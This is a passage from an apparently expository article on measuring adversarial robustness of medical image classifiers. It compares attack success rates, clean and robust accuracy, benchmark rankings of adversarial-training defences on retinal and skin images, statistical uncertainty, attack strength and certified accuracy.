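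Other numbers for the same melanoma model do not fit the definition of the fooling ratio. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 0.0%, so its answer must have changed on every image it first got right. The fooling ratio should therefore be at least 87.5%, but Xu and colleagues report 85.5%. Under a weaker PGD attack, accuracy fell to 10.8%, which requires a fooling ratio of at least 76.7%, but they report 74.7%.

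Both values are exactly two points too low. They would fit a clean accuracy of 85.5%, so the accuracy and the fooling ratio probably come from slightly different runs or sets of images. The error is too small to affect the conclusion that the undefended model fails under PGD. It also barely affects the calculation above. With a clean accuracy of 85.5%, the conditional ASR is 74% and the formula based on the accuracies gives 65%. But a two-point discrepancy would matter when comparing similar defences, and readers can detect it only because the paper gives both metrics.

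A more basic problem is that a model can have a relatively low fooling rate even when it no longer works under attack. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) computed a single perturbation for each network and added it to every image. On a chest X-ray test set with equal numbers of healthy and pneumonia images, the fooling rate was 81.7% for Inception V3 but only about 50% for VGG16 and VGG19, the lowest of the seven networks tested. Yet under attack VGG16 classified most images as pneumonia and VGG19 classified most as normal, so both had almost stopped distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. Their fooling rates stayed near 50% because the answer each now gave was already correct for half of the images.

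As a control, Hirano and colleagues also added random perturbations of the same size. These changed 14.1% of Inception V3's answers on skin photographs but only 2.4% on chest X-rays. Some of the fooling rate on skin photographs may therefore reflect a model that was already unstable.

Ghamizi and colleagues list both of these papers under "success rate" in their survey of chest X-ray studies, but for untargeted attacks both papers report changes in prediction. At least two of the four studies listed there therefore use a different formula from the survey's own.

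### Targeted attacks

Hirano and colleagues score a targeted attack by the share of all images that the model assigns to the target class. This rate is above zero even without an attack, because some images belong to that class and the model may assign others to it by mistake.

In one skin dataset, about 65% of the unaltered images already counted as successes when the target was an ordinary mole, compared with about 10% when it was melanoma. Suppose an attack reaches an 85% success rate for both targets and no image leaves the target class. It has then changed the classification of 57% of the images not already classified as moles (20 of 35 percentage points), but 83% of those not already classified as melanoma (75 of 90).

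*Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* shows the same problem with random perturbations, which reached a "targeted success rate" of about 35–45% on the smaller of two chest X-ray networks when the target was "normal" or "pneumonia". Comparisons of targeted attacks should therefore include the rate without an attack.

Dong and colleagues remove most of this baseline by choosing each target at random from the incorrect classes. They still calculate the targeted rate over all images, but calculate the untargeted rate over only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the two rates in their benchmark are not directly comparable.

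A model can misdiagnose many attacked images and still have a low targeted attack success rate (ASR). If an attacker tries to make a model classify a mole as melanoma and the model predicts "vascular lesion" instead, the targeted attack has failed, but the diagnosis is still wrong. A model could therefore have a targeted ASR and an accuracy of zero on the same attacked images.

### How papers describe an improvement

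Papers that define ASR the same way can still describe the benefit of a defence differently. Suppose a defence lowers the conditional ASR from 80% to 60%. The reduction is 20 percentage points, or 25% of the original rate. The share of correct answers that survive the attack doubles from 20% to 40%, so a paper could also claim a 100% improvement. All three descriptions are correct, but readers need the ASR before and after the defence to see that the attack still changes most of the correct answers.

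Relative reductions look most impressive when the original attack success rate is low. Falls from 4% to 2% and from 80% to 40% are both 50% reductions, but the first prevents only two successful attacks per 100 images, while the second prevents 40.

Retention rates have a similar problem, because authors can divide by different baselines. Suppose an undefended model has 92% clean accuracy, and a defended version has 80% clean accuracy and 72% under attack. Under attack, the defended model retains 90% of its own clean accuracy but only 78% of the undefended model's. Without an attack, it retains 87% of the undefended model's clean accuracy. *Enhancing resilience against adversarial attacks in medical imaging* does not define "performance retention rate" in its abstract, so the figure could be any of these three. If the baseline is the defended model's own clean accuracy and the attack corrects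 no errors, retention equals one minus the conditional ASR. Model B would then score higher than model A in the worked example.

"Attacks blocked" is even less precise. It can mean the share of attacked images that the model classifies correctly, the share of previously successful attacks that now fail, or the share of attacked images that a detector rejects.

### A defence paper with several possible readings

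Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, use several of these phrases together. They tested three defences for a network that classifies skin lesions and described the results as follows:

| Defence | Effect on attacks | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Success rate reduced "by 58%" | "12% drop" |
| Defensive distillation | "38% reduction" in success rates | Not stated |
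| Hybrid of adversarial training and image cleaning | "Blocked 72%" of adversarial inputs | "Preserved 89%", "just a 3% drop" |

The text gives no formula for ASR and no success rate for the undefended network, and it leaves unclear which attack the numbers refer to. The methods section describes Nightshade, a tool that alters training images so that a model learns the wrong associations, while the results for adversarial training refer to evasion attacks, which alter images after training. With Nightshade, "before" and "after" would refer to two differently trained models instead of two versions of the same image, so the four counts would mean something different.

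The two statements about the hybrid's clean accuracy conflict if both are relative. Gerhart and Iyangar write that it preserved 89% of the model's original clean accuracy, which is a relative loss of 11%, not 3%. If the 3% means percentage points, both figures can be right, but only if three points equal 11% of the original accuracy. That would make the original accuracy about 27%, barely better than guessing among the five classes in their experiment. Most likely, 89% is the hybrid's actual clean accuracy and the undefended network had about 92%. Adversarial training's "12% drop" would then leave a clean accuracy of 80% if it means percentage points and 81% if it is relative.

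The 58% reduction is more ambiguous because the original ASR, $B$, is missing. A relative reduction leaves $0.42B$, while a reduction in percentage points leaves $B - 0.58$, which is lower by $0.58(1-B)$. If the attack originally succeeded on every image, both readings leave 42%. If it succeeded on 60%, the relative reading leaves 25% and the percentage-point reading leaves 2%. An original rate below 58% would rule out the percentage-point reading.

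The hybrid that "blocked" 72% of inputs combines adversarial training, image compression and noise-removing filters. The paper describes no detector that rejects images, so "blocked" probably means that the attack failed to change the diagnosis. If the 72% covers all attacked images, accuracy under attack is 72%. If it covers only images the network first classified correctly, and clean accuracy was 89%, accuracy under attack is about 64%. It could also mean that 72% of the attacks that fooled the undefended network now fail, in which case the result again depends on $B$.

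Gerhart and Iyangar call the hybrid their most effective strategy, but the published text does not establish whether it stopped more attacks than adversarial training alone. If 72% blocked means an ASR of 28%, adversarial training alone would leave fewer successful attacks when the baseline ASR, $B$, was below 67% if its 58% reduction was relative, or below 86% if the reduction was in percentage points. The hybrid would still have the higher clean accuracy.

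## One benchmark ranked by three metrics

Comparing defences requires clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for every model, including the undefended one. Dong and colleagues report both for five kinds of adversarial training in their medical benchmark, posted in 2023 and revised in 2024. The benchmark doesn't show how good defences are today, and there are newer tests, such as the one in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. But its tables are detailed enough to calculate clean accuracy, robust accuracy and conditional attack success rate (ASR) for the same models on the same images, and the three metrics don't all rank the same defence first.

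### The models and the data

The main comparison uses Messidor, a collection of 1,200 retinal photographs that doctors have graded for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Dong and colleagues trained on 960 randomly chosen photographs, which leaves 240 for testing. They ran the task with two classes and with all four grades. Their main network was ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, which they trained without a defence and with each of these methods:

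- PGD-AT, the standard form of adversarial training, uses PGD attacks with a fixed budget.
- TRADES penalises any difference between the model's answers before and after an attack.
- MART puts extra weight on training images that the model misclassifies.
- HAT adds further altered images, labelled by an ordinarily trained network, to limit the loss of clean accuracy.
- MPAdvT varies the strength of the attack during training.

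Xu and colleagues designed MPAdvT for diagnostic models. They argue that training with a fixed budget leaves a model fragile if the budget is too small and inaccurate if the budget is too large. Their program therefore draws a new budget for each batch of images, between 0.01 and 0.04 (about 3 to 10 grey levels), and runs between one and five attack steps. It leaves about half of the batches unaltered.

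The undefended ResNet-18 classified only 71.3% of the test images correctly with two classes and 50.0% with four. Xu and colleagues report 89.0% on Messidor for a different network, Inception V3, in a task with more than two classes. Because the benchmark compares defences on a model that makes many mistakes even without an attack, natural error has a large effect on the rankings.

### The rankings at 8/255

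These are the two-class results under AutoAttack at 8/255. The conditional ASR can be calculated exactly from the two accuracies, because AutoAttack's standard program attacks only images the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 20.0% | 68.0% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 25.4% | 59.1% |
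| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| PGD-AT | 58.8% | 42.1% | 28.4% |
| MART | 55.0% | 49.2% | 10.5% |
| Constant classifier | at least 50% | the same | 0.0% |

Clean and robust accuracy rank the six trained models in almost opposite orders. The order reverses for 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception is MPAdvT and PGD-AT, because MPAdvT scores slightly higher on both. A paper that reported only clean accuracy would recommend HAT as the best defence, and one that reported only robust accuracy would recommend MART.

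At this budget, conditional ASR ranks the trained models in the same order as robust accuracy. The defences differ by at most 7.5 points in clean accuracy but by 29.2 points in robust accuracy, so dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy barely affects the order.

The constant classifier still beats every defence on robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is low enough to reveal the problem only if the two classes are about equally common. If the larger class made up 56% of the test images, the constant classifier would beat MART on clean accuracy too.

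MART itself might be robust partly because it gives the same answer too often. It classified 132 images correctly before the attack and 118 of those correctly after it. A model could achieve this by recognising signs of disease that a small perturbation cannot hide, or by assigning most images to one class. Separate accuracies for healthy and diseased eyes would distinguish between these explanations.

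The same doubt applies to one of the original results for MPAdvT. Xu and colleagues made sequences of images with ordinary disturbances such as blur, tilt and changes in brightness, and measured the flip probability, which is how often a model's answer changed from one image to the next. MPAdvT lowered it from 9.5% to 0.0% for their melanoma model and from 12.4% to 0.0% for their Messidor model. A classifier that always gives the same answer would also score 0.0%. The defended Messidor model was right on only 31.1% of images under a PGD attack at 4/255, so its stable answers did not show that it diagnosed well.

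### The rankings at 1/255

Under a much weaker attack, conditional ASR and robust accuracy no longer rank the models in the same order. The table lists the same models' results under AutoAttack at 1/255, in order of robust accuracy.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|
| MPAdvT | 58.7% | 1.3% |
| TRADES | 58.3% | 6.1% |
| PGD-AT | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| HAT | 56.7% | 9.3% |
| MART | 54.6% | 0.7% |
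| Undefended | 12.8% | 82.0% |

MART is the best defence by conditional ASR and the worst by robust accuracy. It classified 132 images correctly before the attack and misclassified only one of them under attack, while HAT misclassified 14 of its 150. But HAT still classified 136 images correctly under attack, five more than MART, because it had started with 18 more.

The two metrics disagree at 1/255 because robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error, and conditional ASR ignores natural error. Almost all of MART's robust error at 1/255 is natural error (45.0 points, compared with 0.4 points of boundary error), so conditional ASR measures only the small part on which MART does well. At 8/255, boundary error ranges from 5.8 points for MART to 42.5 for HAT. These differences outweigh the differences in natural error, so the two metrics agree.

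On skin images at 1/255, the metrics disagree about HAT instead of MART. In the two-class version of that task, HAT had the highest robust accuracy of the five defences, 63.2%, but also the highest conditional ASR, 7.9%. MART had the lowest conditional ASR, 3.6%, but its robust accuracy was only 58.9%. HAT lost a larger share of its correct answers to the attack but still had more left, because its clean accuracy was 68.6% and MART's was 61.1%.

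For choosing a defence, robust accuracy is the better guide in both cases, because it counts the correct diagnoses that remain.

### Combining the two accuracies

Dong and colleagues ask how to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and call a single index that balances them an open research question. One simple index is the accuracy a hospital could expect if an attacker altered a share $p$ of its scans:

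$$A(p) = (1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{rob}}$$

At $p = 0$ this is clean accuracy, and at $p = 1$ it is robust accuracy. In between, a defence is worth its cost once $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

where $L$ is the clean accuracy that the defence loses and $G$ is the robust accuracy that it gains. Compared with the undefended network at 8/255, MPAdvT loses 11.8 points of clean accuracy and gains 42.7 points of robust accuracy. The threshold is therefore 11.8/54.5, or about 22%. MART loses another 4.5 points of clean accuracy and gains another 6.5 points of robust accuracy, so it overtakes MPAdvT at 4.5/11, or about 41%.

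HAT, TRADES and PGD-AT are never the best choice at this budget. MPAdvT scores higher than PGD-AT on both metrics. TRADES has higher clean accuracy than MPAdvT, at 62.1%, but a hospital could match that by sending a random 78% of its scans to MPAdvT and the rest to the undefended network. Its robust accuracy would then be 33.3%, compared with 25.4% for TRADES, even if the attacker knew which network would read each scan. A similar mixture beats HAT.

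The best model also depends on the attack. Dong and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, computing the adversarial examples on MobileNetV2, a lightweight network, and testing them on ResNet-18. The table shows the results of the same formula for AutoAttack at both budgets and for a PGD transfer attack, excluding the constant classifier.

| Attack | Best trained model as the share of attacked scans rises |
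|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | Undefended up to 22%, MPAdvT up to 41%, then MART |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | Undefended up to 17%, HAT up to 20%, TRADES up to 87%, then MPAdvT |
| PGD transfer attack, 8/255 | Undefended up to 18%, HAT up to 33%, then MPAdvT |

MART leads only against AutoAttack at 8/255. Under the transfer attack, all five defences score between 50.0% and 56.1%, so MART's advantage disappears and its low clean accuracy counts against it. TRADES, which never leads at 8/255, has the widest range of any model at 1/255. A hospital that expects attackers not to have access to its model would choose a different defence from one that plans for the model being leaked, even if both expect the same number of attacks.

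Including the constant classifier makes the defences look much worse. If the two classes are equally common, the constant classifier overtakes MART against AutoAttack at 8/255 when $p$ reaches about 86%. If the larger class makes up 56% of the images, no defence is the best choice at that budget for any $p$; the undefended network is best until $p$ reaches about 21%, and the constant classifier is best above that.

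By all these thresholds alone, an ordinary hospital should choose the undefended network, because it shouldn't expect attackers to alter a sixth of its scans. If they altered one scan in a hundred with AutoAttack at 8/255, the undefended network would be right on 70.6% of all scans and HAT, the best defence at that rate, on 62.1%. But the formula counts every error equally, and a deliberately caused error might do more harm, for example if the attacker picks the patients whose wrong diagnosis is most profitable. MPAdvT would be worth using when 1% of scans are attacked only if an error on an attacked scan counted about 27 times as much as any other error.

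Treating $p$ as fixed is also a problem, because an attacker who finds that one hospital has a robust model might try another, and one who finds a fragile model might attack more often. The index is still useful because it requires people to state how common they think attacks are, an assumption otherwise hidden in the choice of metric. Reporting only clean accuracy is the same as setting $p$ to 0, and reporting only robust accuracy is the same as setting it to 1.

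### How much the test set can show

All these rankings come from 240 images, and another 240 patients would have given somewhat different scores. For an accuracy $A$ measured on $N$ images, the usual approximate 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

For MPAdvT's clean accuracy of 59.5%, this gives a margin of ±6.2 points, so its accuracy on all similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 66%. Nearly every score of the defended models has a margin between 5 and 6.5 points.

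Several of the differences in the rankings are far smaller than that. HAT leads TRADES in clean accuracy by a single image. MPAdvT leads PGD-AT by 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy, less than two images each, so even the only pair that kept its order in both rankings could easily have swapped. Measuring a robust accuracy near 43% to within 0.6 points would take about 26,000 test images, and Messidor has only 1,200. At 1/255, MART beats PGD-AT on conditional ASR because the attack succeeds on one image instead of three.

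A difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If each model had its own sample of 240 patients, the margin of error for a difference between two of these defences would be roughly 7 to 9 points. By that margin, MART, MPAdvT and PGD-AT are clearly more robust than TRADES and HAT at 8/255, with robust accuracy at least 16.7 points higher, but the order within each group is uncertain. The undefended network's lead of 8.8 points over HAT in clean accuracy only just exceeds the margin.

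All the models classified the same 240 images, which can make a comparison more precise. HAT classified 18 more unaltered images correctly than MART, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many images only one of the two models got right. If HAT alone was right on 18 images and MART alone on none, the lead would be convincing. If HAT alone was right on 59 and MART alone on 41, the lead would still be 18 images, but chance could easily explain it. A lead of 18 is statistically significant if only one model was right on fewer than about 84 images. The published percentages don't show how many such images there were, so researchers who want others to compare their defences should publish each model's answer for each image.

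These errors also affect the thresholds for $p$. MPAdvT's loss of 11.8 points compared with the undefended network has a margin of error of about 8.4 points if the samples are treated as separate. That alone could move the 22% threshold to anywhere between 7% and 32%. The 41% threshold is even less certain, because neither MART's loss in clean accuracy nor its gain in robust accuracy, compared with MPAdvT, is clearly different from zero.

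MPAdvT's published scores on Messidor with ResNet-18 also don't fit a single test on 240 images, although those given above for HAT, TRADES, PGD-AT and MART all correspond to whole numbers of images. MPAdvT's clean accuracy of 59.5% lies between 142 images (59.2%) and 143 (59.6%), and its robust accuracy of 42.7% lies between 102 (42.5%) and 103 (42.9%). These discrepancies are tiny, but MPAdvT's lead over PGD-AT is tiny too. MPAdvT's scores may be averages over several runs or come from a different test set.

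The margin of error also does not cover everything that could change the results. Retraining the same network from different random weights gives a slightly different model, and a different random choice of 960 training images would change it further. Repeated training runs would show how large these effects are.

### When one defence leads on both accuracies

The near-reversal of the rankings disappeared when Dong and colleagues repeated the four-class task with a much larger network, Wide-ResNet-28-10. With that network, the five defences ranked in the same order by clean accuracy as by robust accuracy. The table gives the results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

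| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 63.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| HAT | 61.2% | 43.9% | 28.3% |
| MPAdvT | 59.2% | 43.7% | 26.2% |
| TRADES | 58.5% | 42.8% | 26.8% |
| PGD-AT | 57.9% | 41.5% | 28.3% |
| MART | 56.6% | 40.3% | 28.8% |

HAT has the highest clean and robust accuracy of the defences, so it is the best choice for any value of $p$. Its clean accuracy is only 2.5 points below the undefended network's, so it becomes worthwhile once an attacker alters about 5% of scans, compared with 22% for the best defence of ResNet-18. MART, the most robust defence of ResNet-18, is the least robust here. MPAdvT has the lowest conditional ASR, so the third metric still puts a different defence first. HAT's lead over MPAdvT in robust accuracy is only 0.2 points, less than one image in 240, so its first place is also uncertain.

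The change in HAT's position is hard to explain. On the same four-class task with ResNet-18, its robust accuracy was 1.7%, or four images out of 240. With MobileNetV2 it was 27.5%, again the highest of the five defences. Dong and colleagues say that robustness correlates strongly with a network's capacity, which could explain the result for Wide-ResNet but not why HAT worked so much better on MobileNetV2, which is smaller than ResNet-18. They attribute the weak results of HAT and TRADES on ResNet-18 to the way these methods generate attacks during training, but then both methods should have done poorly on the other networks. Different training settings are a more likely cause. For instance, a setting that balances clean accuracy and stability poorly in TRADES could put it near the bottom of a ranking.

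A defended model can also have higher clean accuracy than an undefended one. On two-class skin images, HAT reached 68.6% with ResNet-18, while the undefended network reached 64.9%. If the test set was the usual 750 images, that lead is too small to rule out chance when the samples are treated as independent. Ma and Liang (2020) conclude that their own training method can lift the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in both classification and segmentation (outlining a structure in an image). They report that it improved both clean accuracy and robustness in one application.

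The most consistent result in the benchmark is that MPAdvT slightly outperforms PGD-AT. The benchmark compares them under AutoAttack at 8/255 on four tasks (two- and four-class retinal, two- and three-class skin), each with a larger and a smaller network. MPAdvT had higher robust accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.8 points, and higher clean accuracy in seven, with a tie in the other. The comparisons share test images, so they are not independent, but together they are better evidence than any single gap. They favour MPAdvT however a hospital weighs robust accuracy against clean accuracy.

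## How the strength of the attack changes every score

Like every robust accuracy on Messidor, MPAdvT's small lead over PGD-AT depends on which attacks the testers ran. A stronger attack might lower both scores, and might lower one more than the other.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Testers use attacks to search for adversarial examples instead.

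Random testing is an especially poor way to find failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker searching deliberately might find one quickly.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to test the attack. The tester changes a copy of the defended model as little as possible to plant a known adversarial example within the budget. If the attack can't find an adversarial example in the copy, its failure on the original model is poor evidence of robustness. Success on the copy is less conclusive, because a planted example might be easier to find than a natural one.

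### What moves the number

The number of attack steps can change a score as much as the budget does. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) trained networks of several depths on three kinds of medical image, repeating the training ten times for each on different splits of the data. The table shows average results for two undefended networks on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The budget was 2, apparently in grey levels.

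| Network | No attack | FGSM, one step | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 95.5% | 63.9% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 68.7% | 36.1% |

Under the one-step attack, the deeper network looks more robust, but its lead of 4.8 points is small compared with the variation between training runs. Under the 20-step attack, the shallower network leads by almost 20 points, far more than that variation can explain.

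An attack's strength also depends on its step size. An attack that starts from the original image and takes ten steps of half a grey level can move a pixel by at most five levels, so it cannot use all of an eight-level budget. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, so testers can run it again from other points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model. If one run has a 10% chance of fooling the model on some image, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs does so is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

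Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same model at the same budget. The developers of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network measured 45.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. In their 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues measured 48.3% for the same network using the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. Both figures are upper bounds on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack at that budget, so the lower one is the better estimate.

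The attacker's knowledge can change the score much more. The next table gives results at 8/255 for four of the eight CIFAR-10 models in that benchmark. The white-box attacks take the defence into account. The transfer attack uses a TRADES network as its surrogate, and the query attack, NES, estimates gradients from up to 20,000 of the target's outputs.

| Defence | White-box BIM | Transfer BIM | Query attack (NES) |
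|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% |
| JPEG compression | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% |

Each column has a different winner. Under the transfer attack, JPEG compression reaches 58.9% accuracy, which is lower than the undefended network's score, but someone who tested it only with that attack could report it as a success. The transfer result mainly shows that perturbations computed on a TRADES network don't work well on other networks.

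Transfer scores in medical imaging also depend on how much the attacker's surrogate model has in common with the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested attacks on eye photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Attacks transferred much better when both models started from ImageNet weights, even if their architectures differed, and considerably worse when the models were trained on different data. Earlier medical studies assumed the attacker had exactly the same training data as the hospital, which makes transfer attacks look more dangerous than they would be against a model trained on private scans.

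*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and argues that tests without adaptive attacks have very little value. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) found that five published medical defences failed against an attacker who knew about them.

### Defences that use randomness

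Random self-ensemble adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. Its accuracy against the query attack is 79.7%, probably because the model's fluctuating outputs make the attack's gradient estimates useless. A white-box attacker can average the gradient over many random draws of the noise, a method called expectation over transformation, which reduces accuracy to 23.5%.

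A defender may legitimately keep the random draws secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts fresh randomness at each classification, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. The attacker then has to find a perturbation that works for most draws, which is harder than finding one for a single known draw.

Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, because the model may classify the same image differently each time. If it is right 90% of the time on a certain attacked scan, a single test will probably count that scan as correct, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Papers on random defences should report how many draws the attack averaged over and how many times the model classified each attacked image.

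### Signs of a weak test

Readers can often spot a weak attack from the published scores alone. These are the most useful signs:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step one. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points this out in the original tests of a defence called SABRE, where accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM.
- Accuracy rises with the budget, as top-1 accuracy did in chest X-ray tests by Ghamizi and colleagues. A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so a good attack should never do worse with it.
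- Accuracy stays high at an enormous budget. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class.
- A transfer or query attack does more damage than the white-box attack. A white-box attacker could have run those attacks as well.
- Random noise causes errors that the attack missed. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) recommends a random search within the threat model as a check for this.
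- Accuracy is still falling at the last step. The checklist in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes confirming that the attack has converged.
- A rival defence scores far below its known result. SABRE's tests gave adversarial training with PGD 30% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, when the correct figure was above 90%.

Testing a defence against many attacks doesn't make the evaluation reliable if the attacks are too similar. Dong and colleagues left PGD out of their benchmark because it gives much the same results as BIM. Adding an attack that doesn't use gradients would reveal more than adding a fourth version of PGD.

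### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Standard tests leave less room for such mistakes. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust models for everyday photographs. Its organisers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The software warns when a result may be unreliable, and outside researchers can submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the top CIFAR-10 model in the 2021 version, extra attacks lowered the score only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

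AutoAttack is less reliable for some defences, so RobustBench excludes three kinds of model: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that use randomness, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify. Croce and colleagues argue that these features often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust, and that each such defence needs its own adaptive attack.

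Many image-cleaning filters can make a gradient-based attack fail even when a harmful perturbation exists. A filter that rounds pixel values, for example, gives the same output for slightly different inputs, so the gradient through it is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. Running AutoAttack on the network behind the filter doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the filter out of the attack.

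AutoAttack has a mode for random defences that averages gradients over 20 random draws but uses only two of its four attacks. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested the standard version with ten draws on models that randomly transform each image, and found it much less effective than attacks designed to average over draws. Testing with AutoAttack therefore gives good evidence of robustness for an adversarially trained network but weak evidence for one with a random defence.

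*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues that the standard test is unrealistically strong, because at 8/255 even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images. This objection is fair for systems that include a detector, but AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, so high detection rates against it don't show that a detector would catch an adaptive attack.

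### One budget, a curve or an average

Even with a perfect attack, accuracy at one budget doesn't show what accuracy would be at another. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget and, in a second curve, against the number of steps or queries. If two models' curves cross, their ranking depends on the budget, as it did for MPAdvT and MART on Messidor.

Suppose model A classifies 80% of unaltered images correctly and loses 5 percentage points for every grey level of attack budget. Model B starts at 60% and loses 2.5 points per level. Their accuracy curves cross at a budget of 8/255, where both score 40%.

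| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 4/255 | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy at 12/255 | 20% | 30% |
| Average from 0 to 8/255 | 60% | 50% |
| Average from 0 to 16/255 | 40% | 40% |
| Average from 0 to 24/255 | 27% | 30% |

The averages in the table are the area under each curve up to a limit $E$, divided by $E$. They have a simple interpretation. If $r_i$ is the smallest budget at which an attack can make the model misclassify image $i$, with $r_i = 0$ for images that it already misreads, then

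$$\bar{A}(E) = \frac{1}{E}\int_0^E A_{\text{rob}}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\min(r_i, E)}{E}$$

An image that withstands every budget up to $E$ scores 1, and one that fails halfway scores 0.5. Averaging uses more information than a single budget does, but the tester still has to make an arbitrary choice of $E$, which in this example decides which model scores higher.

Curves also cross in real tests. In the 2019 benchmark, TRADES beat PGD-AT against white-box attacks at a budget of 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) and lost to it at 0.15 (about 38). This reversal has little practical importance, because Curl and colleagues call even a change of 32 grey levels clearly visible. A crossing matters more at budgets an attacker might plausibly use.

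Rodriguez and colleagues found that the ranking of two models reversed at a much smaller budget. On skin images, their adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 89.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.1% for ResNet-8. Under PGD at a budget of 1, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 74.9%, while ResNet-8's fell only to 82.4%. The 1.5-point difference on unaltered images could easily be chance, and they don't report how much either model's accuracy varied over repeated training.

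Their paper also plots "average accuracy", which is averaged over ten training runs at each budget, not over budgets. They concluded from the curves that, among undefended networks with similar clean accuracy, simpler ones are more robust. On chest X-rays at a budget of 1, a five-layer network kept 88.4% accuracy under PGD and ResNet-50 kept 0.8%. They chose that budget because it gave the widest gap between the most and least robust networks of any they tested.

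For skin images, the widest gap came at a budget of 0.1. If that means a tenth of a grey level, an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store the attack, because each pixel would round back to its original value. The "simpler" five-layer network also has large filters with about 8.5 million weights in total, so the result may depend more on its depth or filter size than on how many weights it has.

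Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that hospitals that can't defend a model choose the smallest one that performs adequately, but this advice doesn't apply to defended models. After adversarial training, ResNet-8 was the most robust of four ResNets on chest X-rays and skin images, but ResNet-50 was the most robust on OCT scans, at 68.0% compared with 47.3% for ResNet-8.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound, so the true value lies between it and accuracy under attack:

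$$A_{\text{cert}}(\epsilon) \le A_{\text{rob}}(\epsilon) \le A_{\text{attack}}(\epsilon)$$

Suppose a model classifies 600 of 1,000 chest X-rays correctly under the best available attack, and 350 of those 600 are certified, meaning that a proof rules out any adversarial example within the allowed perturbations. Robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%. For the other 250 of the 600, nobody has found an adversarial example or proved that there is none. A better attack could lower the 60%, and a better proof could raise the 35%. One defence is certain to be more robust than another on these images only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack.

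Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, is one way to obtain certificates. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the model gives that answer for at least a share $p$ of the copies, the answer cannot change within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

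where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. Because the program estimates $p$ from a sample, the guarantee comes with a small, known chance of error.

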